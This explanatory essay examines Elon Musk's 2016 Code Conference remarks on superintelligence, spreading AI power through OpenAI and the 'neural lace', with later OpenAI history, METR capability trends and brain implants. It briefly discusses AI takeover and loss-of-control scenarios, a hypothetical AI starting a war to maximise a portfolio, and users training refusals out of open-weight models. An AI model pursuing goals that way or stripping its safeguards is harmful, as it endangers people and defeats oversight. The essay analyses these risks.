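# Elon Musk's remarks on AI risk at the 2016 Code Conference

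## What did Musk say about AI at the 2016 Code Conference?

Journalists Walt Mossberg and Kara Swisher interviewed Elon Musk on 1 June 2016 at the Code Conference, the news site Recode's annual gathering of technology executives, in Rancho Palos Verdes, California. Musk was chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX and had co-founded OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory, six months earlier. They spent much of the evening discussing rockets, Mars and cars. On AI, Musk argued against concentrating its power in a few people. He also said people might need a "neural lace", a link between brain and computer, to avoid becoming like house cats to far more intelligent machines. Near the end, he told an audience member that the odds that our world is not a computer simulation are one in billions.

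Musk named two remedies that evening. He was already backing one, OpenAI, and within a year he backed the other by starting Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants.

### The interview and its record

The conference ran from 31 May to 2 June, and Musk spoke on the Wednesday evening (The Washington Times, 2016). Nusca (2016), in *Elon Musk Wants to Enable Entrepreneurship on Mars*, reported that he arrived late because his jet's landing gear would not retract during the flight. The talk lasted about 90 minutes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk shares views on tech, cars, and life during Code Conference*. SiliconANGLE's *The power of AI should not be concentrated* (2016) places the start of the AI discussion at roughly the 40-minute mark of the video, and Business Insider's *Here's the question Elon Musk talked about so much* places the simulation answer at an hour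 and a quarter. The roughly 35 minutes between them is a short time for such a broad argument, and Musk gave most of its steps only a sentence or two.

The simulation question came from an audience member, whom TheBlaze's *Elon Musk Estimates Chance That We're NOT Living in a Computer Simulation* (2016) identifies as the technology journalist Josh Topolsky. ACS's *Elon Musk says We're Likely Living in a Simulation* (2016) loosely traces the question to a 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

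Recode published the full video but no official transcript, according to *Code Conference (2016)*, an entry on the fan site Musk Wiki that assembles Musk's words from press quotations. Most people who know the talk also know it through press quotations, which differ in wording. When Mossberg asked whether any of the big technology companies worried him, Musk answered "I won't name a name, but there is only one", according to SiliconANGLE. Hunter (2016), in *Musk Expects an Apple Car by 2020, Fears One Company's AI Use*, quotes him as saying "I won't name names", and Android Authority (2016) has "I wouldn't name a name".

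That discrepancy doesn't affect the meaning, but two others do. Business Insider's reporter, in a piece that the South China Morning Post carried, wrote that AI would treat people as pets even in the most "banal" situation. Ricker's report for The Verge, *Elon Musk*, has "benign", as does Hoffman's *Elon Musk Thinks A.I. Will Take Over*. "Benign" is almost certainly right, since several outlets quote Musk using the word elsewhere in the same interview. "Banal" would make life as a pet the ordinary outcome, but Musk meant that it is what happens if things go well, which is a much stranger thing to warn people about.

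The other discrepancy is that Hoffman's quotation leaves out the word "maybe". Hoffman quotes Musk as saying that a digital layer in the brain is the solution "that seems the best one", but *Elon Musk thinks we should insert 'neural laces' into our brains*, from Digital Trends, and ScienceAlert both have "seems maybe the best". So Musk was suggesting the idea tentatively, at least that evening. He sounded surer by Saturday, 4 June, when he called a neural lace "the thing that really matters" for achieving symbiosis with machines, in a tweet reproduced by ScienceAlert.

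### AI in mid-2016

AI was in the news that spring, but the systems were narrow, and nobody was selling anything close to a general intelligence. In March, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's top players of the board game Go. SiliconANGLE noted that many AI developers had expected this to be several years away. Google had just announced a more conversational voice assistant, and Amazon was connecting its own, Alexa, to more and more products from other companies. Microsoft had recently apologized for a chatbot that picked up racist remarks on Twitter. In a June article on the neural lace, Hoffman pointed out that Siri, Apple's phone assistant, still wasn't very good at understanding requests.

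The other executives at the conference talked about AI mainly as a business. Fortune's *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a Reuters report, collects their remarks. Sundar Pichai of Google saw a "huge opportunity" and thought his company was ahead of Amazon, Apple and Microsoft in machine learning. Jeff Bezos said that Amazon had 1,000 employees working on Alexa and that "we're on the edge of a golden era", with a profound effect on society over the next 20 years. Ginni Rometty of IBM had no doubt that within five years AI would influence every decision people made, including those in health care, education and finance. Pichai and others conceded that work on machines that teach themselves was in its infancy, but they were talking about the current state of the technology rather than its eventual outcome, which was what worried Musk.

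An attendee who wrote about the day for Cisco said that until Musk spoke, the commentary was "pro-AI, for the most part" and covered practical uses much more than "what-if" questions. An executive from the home-services firm HomeAdvisor told Reuters that Musk's talk of augmenting brains had got people thinking "on a philosophical level" rather than about next year's products.

Musk was already known for his warnings about AI when he spoke at the conference. In August 2014 he had tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". A few months later he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that, if he had to guess, AI was the biggest threat to humanity's survival. Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* reports the comparison people remembered from that talk. Musk told the students that in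 the stories, there is always a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon, and it never works out. In 2015 he joined Stephen Hawking and dozens of researchers in an open letter that called for study of AI's effects on society. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, thought Musk was being alarmist, as Metz (2018) later reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

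The demon story is about something its maker cannot control. The attendee who wrote about the Code Conference for Cisco, however, thought Musk was worried less about AI as a concept than about the people who might control it, and SiliconANGLE's reporter understood him in much the same way. Both accounts fairly reflect his emphasis but leave out part of what he said.

### The argument, step by step

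Reporters covered Musk's remarks in separate stories, one about the company he wouldn't name, another about cyborgs, and another about the simulation hypothesis. His remarks on AI belong together, with each leading to the next.

Musk's argument begins with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. SiliconANGLE quotes him on "some digital super intelligence that exceeds us all by a lot", which he introduced with an "if". In Ricker's account he was less tentative, saying "If you assume any rate of advancement in AI, we'll be left behind", and by a lot. This premise doesn't require a forecast of when machines will overtake people, because even slow progress would eventually get there. It does assume that progress won't level off below or around human level, which Musk seems to have taken for granted. He used the same kind of premise in his simulation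 answer, where he said "any rate of improvement at all" in video games would eventually make them indistinguishable from reality.

Musk then said that "not all AI futures are benign", the line that most outlets picked up. He used "benign" to describe a future in which very capable AI does people no harm, and said that if a superintelligence is coming, it is very important that it be benign. He did not define the word further. It is weaker than it sounds, because Musk counted the future in which people live as pets as benign, though he plainly didn't want it. When he described the purpose of OpenAI, he spoke instead of raising the probability "that the future will be good". On his account, then, a future can fall short either because AI does harm or because it does none but still leaves people in a position they would hate.

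Musk dwelt on the harm of concentrated power. He said it was important that the power of AI "not be concentrated in the hands of a few", a phrase that SiliconANGLE and The Christian Science Monitor both quote. He also said he did not know many people who loved the idea of living under a despot. It is unclear whom he meant by a despot. The Verge's report, in the copy on MacSurfer, allows for either an AI or the people in charge of it. PCMag's reporter, whose account appears in Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'*, took Musk to mean a human tyrant who gets hold of the technology.

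OpenAI was Musk's answer to this danger. He wanted AI to be democratized, with its power spread among many people rather than held by one company or state. Everyone would have an AI agent, a program that acts on its owner's behalf, and if someone tried to do something terrible, the others could together overcome that person.

Even if spreading AI widely kept any company or tyrant from ending up on top, people would still be in danger of being left behind, because they would be far less intelligent than the machines around them, including their own agents. "We would be like a pet", Musk said. His remedy was the neural lace, a name he borrowed from the science fiction of Iain M. Banks. It would be a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Musk imagined it as a further layer of the brain that would work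 with the rest as closely as the existing layers work with one another. The two proposals are independent, since AI could be widely shared without neural laces, and neural laces could exist but be affordable only to a few people.

Musk's answer about simulation is not part of this argument, although he linked the two subjects. He told the audience that nearly every conversation he had been having turned into "the AI slash simulation conversation", until he and his brother agreed to ban the topic from hot tubs.

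### What he left out

Musk said that a superintelligence must be benign, but neither of his proposals is a method for making it benign. OpenAI, as he described it, would determine who has the AI, and the neural lace would change people. Building a very capable system that reliably does what its makers intend, and choosing intentions that don't go wrong, is a technical problem. The press accounts of the interview quote nothing from him on how to solve it.

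In a clip from Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*, which Fortune (2016) published in August, Musk said the biggest risk was that AI would follow the will of the people who set its utility function, the formal statement of the goal it tries to maximize. In his example, a fund manager tells an AI only to increase the value of a portfolio, and the AI helps to start a war because war is profitable. He added that a goal could turn out badly "even if its intent is benign". At the conference he had used "benign" to describe outcomes, and the difficulty is in getting from a benign intent to a benign outcome. The example applies even if the fund manager isn't a despot and doesn't hold an unusual share of the world's AI.

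The reports of the interview also give no date for superintelligence and no probability of catastrophe. They cover only part of the 90 minutes, so they could have missed a passing figure, but reporters who seized on "one in billions" would hardly have left out a probability of catastrophe. Musk did give dates for other things that night, predicting people on Mars by 2025 and an Apple car no earlier than 2020. Bezos and Rometty had both attached a span of years to their forecasts about AI. Musk's premise of "any rate of advancement" gave him no way to do the same. It implies only that machines will eventually surpass people, whether in ten years or a thousand, which also makes the claim very hard to prove wrong.

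Musk has since given figures. In October 2024, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, according to *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He was then raising billions for his own AI company, xAI. In July 2026, he told the editor of The Economist that AI would exceed human intelligence within five years and that humans would no longer be in charge of the world within ten years, according to *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026).

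## Would spreading AI widely make it safer?

Musk spent only a few sentences at the Code Conference on why AI would be safer in many hands than in one company's. He explained the idea more fully that September in an interview with Sam Altman, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016). Altman had co-founded OpenAI with Musk and was also president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups.

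### The case for many owners

Musk's argument begins with a single company whose AI is "a million times smarter than anything else", as Fox Business quotes him. Nobody could resist whoever controlled that AI. The company might abuse it, or might have the best intentions and still lose it. Musk told Altman that an "evil dictator" could steal it, or a country could send its intelligence agency to do so. "You just don't know who's gonna control that," he said. The risk of theft makes the argument stronger than plain distrust of big companies, because it applies even to a company that everyone trusts.

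Musk proposed giving everyone an AI agent as a safeguard. Alphr's *Elon Musk is scared by Google, but he won’t admit it* quotes him on linking AI power "to each individual's will", so that "the collective will of others could overcome that bad actor". This would work only if most people are decent, which seems a fair assumption, and if the agents are similarly powerful, since a million weak agents may be no help against a very strong one.

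OpenAI was meant to keep any one laboratory from getting far ahead of the rest. As a nonprofit, it had no shareholders who would gain from secrecy, so it could publish what it learned. Musk told Altman that the plan was "the best of the available alternatives" he could come up with, and that somebody else might find a better one.

The founders also wanted their laboratory to be first. In a summer 2015 email reported by The Decoder, Altman told Musk that the laboratory should build "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment". A laboratory that builds general AI first has, at least for a while, the kind of lead that Musk thought nobody should have.

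### "There is only one"

When Mossberg pressed him to name the company that worried him, Musk repeated that there was only one. Alphr's writer concluded by elimination that he meant Google. Facebook, Apple and Amazon were all working on assistants and language, but only Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory behind AlphaGo. Fortune also took him to mean Google, not Facebook, in its August article on the Herzog film.

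Emails that became public during Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI make this close to certain. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that AI was probably unstoppable, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

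Three days after that email he wrote that DeepMind was "causing me extreme mental stress", a line first reported in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He objected to what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In a 2017 email to Musk, two of his co-founders described his worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* mistakenly attributes those words to Musk himself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was the founders' usual term for the better-than-human AI they hoped to build.

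The rivalry was also personal. Musk had persuaded the researcher Ilya Sutskever to leave Google for OpenAI, and he later called this the key moment in the end of his friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page, according to Fortune (2023). It is hard to see whom Musk could have meant at the conference other than Google, though none of the emails mentions the remark.

The trial of Musk's suit in spring 2026 was less useful on this subject. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the judge made it clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers. OpenAI's lawyers did argue that OpenAI had restructured to compete with Google's DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026), so both sides had used the same rival to justify what they did.

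### Misuse and loss of control

Musk knew that his argument addressed people misusing AI, not an AI that nobody controls. He told Altman he didn't think the risk was an AI acting on its own "right off the bat", and was more concerned that someone would use it badly. For the longer run, he relied on his other remedy, the brain implant, which he thought would also solve the control problem.

Distributing more copies of an AI doesn't make it do what its owner wants. If a million people run agents built on the same model, and that model has a hidden flaw in its goals, every agent has the flaw, so they would be poor guards against one another. Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, put the problem bluntly in a January 2018 email to Musk, which OpenAI published: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

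Even as an answer to misuse, the argument assumes that defence keeps pace with attack, which is true of only some dangers. A million agents could probably expose a financial fraud quickly. A new pathogen is harder to counter because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to detect the pathogen, make a vaccine and distribute it, which can't all be done at the speed of software.

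Spreading a dangerous AI widely could create a large total risk even if each owner is very unlikely to misuse it. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people each have an AI that could do irreversible harm, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of using it that way. The chance that nobody does so in a given year is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of catastrophe. Without any defence, each owner's risk would have to fall to about one in a hundred million to bring the yearly chance of catastrophe down to 1%.

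Musk would reply that the others would fight back. If they stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the yearly risk falls from 63% to about 1%, and if they stop 90, it is still about 10%. A single owner also poses a risk. If that owner has a 5% chance per year of becoming a despot or losing the AI to one, and this would be an equal catastrophe, spreading the AI is safer only if the defenders stop more than about 95% of attempts. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the share of attempts that defenders could stop surely differs between fraud, hacking and biology. Musk's conclusion may therefore be right for some capabilities and badly wrong for others, which is a reason to decide on openness separately for each capability.

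### The objections of Alexander and Bostrom

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk, published the best-known objection within days of OpenAI's launch, in the essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between a careful researcher, Dr. Good, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral. Testing an AI for safety takes time, so Dr. Amoral, who skips it, would win if they started even. The hope is that the best researchers will join Dr. Good and build up a lead, which they can then use for testing. If Dr. Good publishes everything, that lead disappears, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and run the AI without testing it. Alexander also argued that if AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as Musk had said, it should no more be open source than they are.

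The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose simulation argument Musk drew on that evening, reached a more mixed verdict in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separated the control problem of getting an AI to do what its designers intend from the political problem of getting those who hold it to use it for the common good. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, and thought that sharing safety techniques and being open about goals would also be good in the long term. Publishing source code and scientific results seemed riskier to him, because it could make the race between developers closer just as advanced AI arrived, and a developer that slowed down for safety might then lose.

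Alexander's argument had reached Musk by 2 January 2016, when Hassabis sent him an email with the subject "congrats on the falcon 9" (reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring*, 2026). Hassabis told Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for counter-arguments. Hassabis had an interest in discouraging OpenAI's plan because he ran the laboratory it existed to compete with, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

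Sutskever, by then OpenAI's leading researcher, replied to Musk that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", a jump to superintelligence so fast that others have no time to react. He agreed that if this happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup."

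In March 2024, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) quoted this exchange to show that Musk had never expected OpenAI to open-source AGI. The quotation in its argument stops just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever says that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". So five months before Musk presented OpenAI to the conference as a way to spread AI's power, its leading scientist was defending openness mainly as a way to hire people.

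"Yup" can still be consistent with what Musk said on stage, since he promised everyone an agent but never the source code. But a person who uses an agent on a company's servers has access to AI without controlling it. The company can change the agent, switch it off, or keep a better one for itself. If the purpose is to stop the owner of the best AI from becoming a despot, lending out agents doesn't achieve it.

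The best reply to Alexander is that no hard takeoff has happened so far. He granted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because no one could then seize power by being the only one to have it. AI has improved quickly since 2015, but over years and at several competing companies, so people have had time to respond to each new model. This reply addresses the speed of improvement but not control, which remains unsolved, and it would fail if AI began to improve itself much faster than outsiders could follow. Another objection is that Alexander's plan relies on Dr. Good staying good after winning.

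### What became of the plan

The founders soon ran into the cost of computers, a difficulty that neither Alexander nor Musk had dwelt on. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that an academic laboratory could once compete with Google, but that the smallest cluster of machines needed to stay competitive had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he wrote that OpenAI should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". The need for so much hardware undermines the idea that a nonprofit can spread power by publishing research, because a reader without a data centre can't build the system a paper describes.

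Musk had doubted the nonprofit structure from the start, suggesting in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. According to OpenAI, which chose which emails to publish while fighting his lawsuit, he and the others agreed by the summer of 2017 that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. They fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly, and described a later board of 16 on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

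Sutskever and Brockman weren't reassured. In September they told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and they objected to a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They were applying to Musk the argument he had made at the Code Conference. He replied that he'd had enough and that they should either leave or carry on as a nonprofit.

The following January, Musk told the team that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He had proposed merging it with Tesla, and when the team declined, he left in February 2018. In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' returns. It then took large investments from Microsoft. In October 2025, it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept about a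 quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, cites a colleague's less favorable description, that the nonprofit's board "no longer had sole control".

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, and his complaint called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). He said he had given his money on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The "Yup" email weakens his claim about the first condition, and his 2017 plans weaken his claim about the second, although those plans were for a for-profit under his own control, not the one Altman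 built.

The court never decided whether OpenAI kept or broke its founding promise. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* that on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form covered only the three-year time limit. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Altman had told the jury that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions.

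Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested the appeal would be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. In July the judge appointed a mediator for his antitrust claims and all other matters without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Two of Musk's companies settled with Apple in September but are still pursuing a separate antitrust case against OpenAI, according to Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*.

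In 2016 Musk feared that one laboratory would dominate AI unless someone intervened, and he had helped to start OpenAI to prevent that. The judge took from the trial that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry", MLex reported. There are now several leading laboratories, partly because of OpenAI, but AI is still in "the hands of a few" very rich companies.

### Open weights and Musk's position now

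Models with open weights are the nearest thing today to what Musk described. Their numerical parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. In late 2026 the best of these come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models. That gap is much smaller than "a million times smarter", so by this measure power is less concentrated than he feared.

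The delay between the release of a closed model and a free one with the same skill may help defenders. If a new closed model can find flaws in software, people can repair them before every attacker has a free model that can find them too. That works only if the company shares its model with defenders first and they fix the flaws in time. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, and users can train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

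Musk's own conduct since leaving OpenAI has been mixed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That same month he started xAI, a direct competitor. The company, now called SpaceXAI, is for-profit, as the Washington Examiner's *Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI mission* noted. It published the weights of its first Grok model in March 2024, shortly after he sued OpenAI for being closed, and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was selling Grok 4. Releasing an older model's weights lets people run that model themselves, but the company keeps the better one.

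In court Musk still argued for an open, nonprofit OpenAI and warned that AI "could kill us all". His forecast this July that humans will not be in charge within ten years fits less well with the 2016 plan, because giving everyone an agent protects people from one another only while the agents obey people.

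## Could a brain implant keep people from becoming "house cats"?

Musk proposed the neural lace to keep people from living like house cats. The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us* called such a life "the good scenario" under its headline.

Musk argued that people have already begun to merge with machines. Musk Wiki quotes him as saying "We're already a cyborg", since anyone with a computer and a phone has "more power than the president had 20 years ago". The weak point is the connection between the person and the device, which techyes' *Neural lace cyborgs elon musk* calls "input / output". Musk thought people were mainly "output bound", because they can take in a whole screen at a glance but reply by tapping with two thumbs.

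Musk's solution was to add a third, digital layer to the brain. The limbic system handles much of emotion and motivation, and the cortex handles much of language and planning. Musk said that these two already work together "symbiotically", as ScienceAlert quotes him, and that a digital layer could do the same. Surgeons might not have to open the skull, he suggested, because veins and arteries already lead to all the neurons. With a "high bandwidth neural interface" to your digital self, he said, "you're no longer a house cat". Bandwidth is the amount of information that passes through a channel per second, measured in bits per second.

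### The trouble with "any rate"

Taken literally, Musk's premise of "any rate of advancement" is too weak to support his conclusion. Suppose AI now scores 10 on some test of intelligence and people score 12. AI gains half a point in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. It improves every year forever, but its total gain after *n* years is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is always less than 1, so it never reaches even 11.

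Shrinking gains can still be enough if they shrink slowly. Yearly gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any given number, although they take 12,367 years to pass 10 points. So Musk's conclusion requires progress that doesn't slow too quickly and that continues well past human level, since he said people would be behind "by a lot". Perhaps by "rate" he meant a constant speed, in which case his conclusion follows. But finding out whether AI progress keeps up its speed requires measuring it.

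METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best-known measurements. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR makes them. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and models usually finish several times faster than people do.

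*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Yearly gains are therefore growing rather than halving. METR found no sign of a slowdown in its data up to this spring, but noted that the first half of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth, so we can't use the fit to predict where progress will level off, if it does.

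The pace seems to be a solid finding. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less clear how far the trend extends beyond tasks that a computer can grade. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks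 with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 41 is a delay of only about 19 months. The delay would be longer if horizons on real work grow more slowly, as Naam found they did at OpenAI between June and October. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, so progress on that kind of work did not stall below human level. Today's evidence supports Musk's conclusion much better than it supports the premise he gave for it in 2016.

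### From science fiction to surgery

In Banks's Culture novels, a neural lace is a fine mesh that grows into a person's brain and links it to computers. The novels are an odd model for Musk's plan, because people in the Culture can have laces and still live rather like well-kept pets in a society run by vastly more intelligent machines called Minds. In *Excession* (1996), a ship's collection of torture instruments includes a neural lace.

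In 2015, a year before the conference, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber and his colleagues tested a real device somewhat like Banks's mesh. They rolled up a soft mesh of electrodes and injected it through a needle into the brains of mice, where it unfolded among the neurons. Smithsonian Magazine, which techyes quotes, described it as "a grid of wires only a few millimeters across". Reuters, in the report that Fortune carried, called Musk's idea an "injectable human-computer link".

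Musk told the audience that he didn't know of a company seriously working on a neural lace, according to Newstalk. But four months earlier, the Australian researchers behind Synchron had published results from sheep. They had put electrodes on a stent, a small mesh tube, and recorded brain signals from inside a vein. Synchron has since implanted its device in people by threading it through the jugular vein to a large vein near the motor cortex, which controls movement. This avoids open brain surgery, but the device has only 16 electrodes, and the wall of the vein separates them from the neurons, so it picks up a coarse signal that is good enough for clicking and choosing from menus.

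That was the route Musk had suggested on stage. Neuralink, which he co-founded later in 2016, went through the skull instead. A surgeon removes a small piece of bone, and a robot inserts thin threads carrying about a thousand electrodes into the cortex. The electrodes sit much closer to individual neurons than Synchron's do, but they can also move. Neuralink's first participant received the implant in January 2024, and most of the threads slipped out of place within weeks. The company recovered the lost performance by changing its software.

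### What the implants can do

Neuralink had enrolled 21 people in its trials by January 2026. Participants with paralysis move a cursor by thinking about moving it, and the company reports that the best of them reach about 10 bits per second. That is equivalent to correctly clicking one random square every second on a grid of 1,024. Each choice takes 10 bits because 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. People using their hands reach 10 to 12 bits per second at best in laboratory movement tasks. This is a wonderful result for someone who can't move their arms, because it brings them level with everyone else, but Musk wanted to go far beyond that.

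Speech is the faster channel. In October 2026 Neuralink announced the first results of VOICE, a trial planned for about six people who have lost the ability to communicate. One participant with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report. The system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8% of the participant's words wrong. Neuralink didn't say whether the participant was copying set sentences or talking freely, so the results may not reflect ordinary conversation. The trial mainly measures harm from the device or the surgery over 12 months, with speech performance as a secondary measure.

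Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, has longer experience with an implant, which he received from a team at the University of California, Davis. When he tries to speak, electrodes in the speech area of his cortex pick up the attempt, and a computer turns it into words and says them aloud. In 2024 the team reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that the system got 97.5% of his words right and that he conversed at about 32 words a minute. Its study of his use of the implant at home appeared in Nature Medicine in June 2026. He can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). He is only one patient, but his results, unlike a first-week speed record, show that an implant can be part of ordinary life for years. In September, Paradromics, an American rival of Neuralink, announced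 that its first participant had used her implant to talk with her grandchildren on the phone.

An AI model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about three-quarters of a word per token, produces about 4,500 words a minute. An ordinary typist manages perhaps 40, so the model is more than 100 times faster. It is still 60 times faster than someone producing 75 words a minute. Healthy people can already speak at about 160 words a minute without surgery, and the model is about 28 times faster than that.

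### Is the channel or the brain too slow?

Musk would expect better implants to close the rest of the gap. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that this is impossible because the brain itself is the slow part. They collected measurements of how fast people process information in many kinds of tasks, and most were near 10 bits per second.

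They calculate the information rate of typing from an expert's speed of 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. By the same method, Neuralink's 75 words a minute come to about 6 bits per second, and the AI model's 4,500 to about 375.

Slow fingers could explain the figure for typing, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. Competitors study the scrambled cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder memorised one of them in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of roughly 12 bits per second. Solving the cube took about as long as studying it. If Musk were right that people are output bound, studying the cube should have been much quicker than solving it.

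Zheng and Meister call the feeling that we think far faster than we can speak "the Musk illusion". In any second we could think or do any one of about a thousand things, so it seems we could do them all at once, but we do them one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any implant, and say he might as well use a telephone.

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough, since their own table gives 39 for speech across 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. But even 50 would be less than a seventh of the AI model's output. A more serious weakness is that people did all these tasks with their ordinary senses and muscles. Jiang (2026), who is broadly sympathetic to their argument, accepts in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist, and that only experiments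 can settle how large it is.

Jiang adds a different limit, which is that the user has to select and approve what the implant sends. A good enough implant could pick up words a person is reading, imagining or deliberately holding back, as well as those the person wants to say. Someone who thinks of an insult and decides against it would not want the implant to send it. Better electrodes don't make people decide faster, and they may give people more to approve.

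Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes high-bandwidth implants, defends them while largely accepting the low figures. He jokes that a modem from 1959 could carry everything a person decides to do. But *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* argues that reading those decisions out of the brain still takes a detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture of a car to capture the few characters on its licence plate. Angle adds that a blind person who wants to see again won't be satisfied with a voice describing the room. These are good reasons to build implants for patients, and they don't depend on anybody thinking faster.

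Nick Bostrom had already raised a related objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that feeding data into the brain faster wouldn't help much, because the hard part is understanding it. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the cortex specialises in making sense of them. He also thought that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from a device outside the body, without the risk of infection or bleeding in the brain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to the whole plan in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, perhaps they have made a mistake somewhere along the way.

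### A faster cat is still a cat

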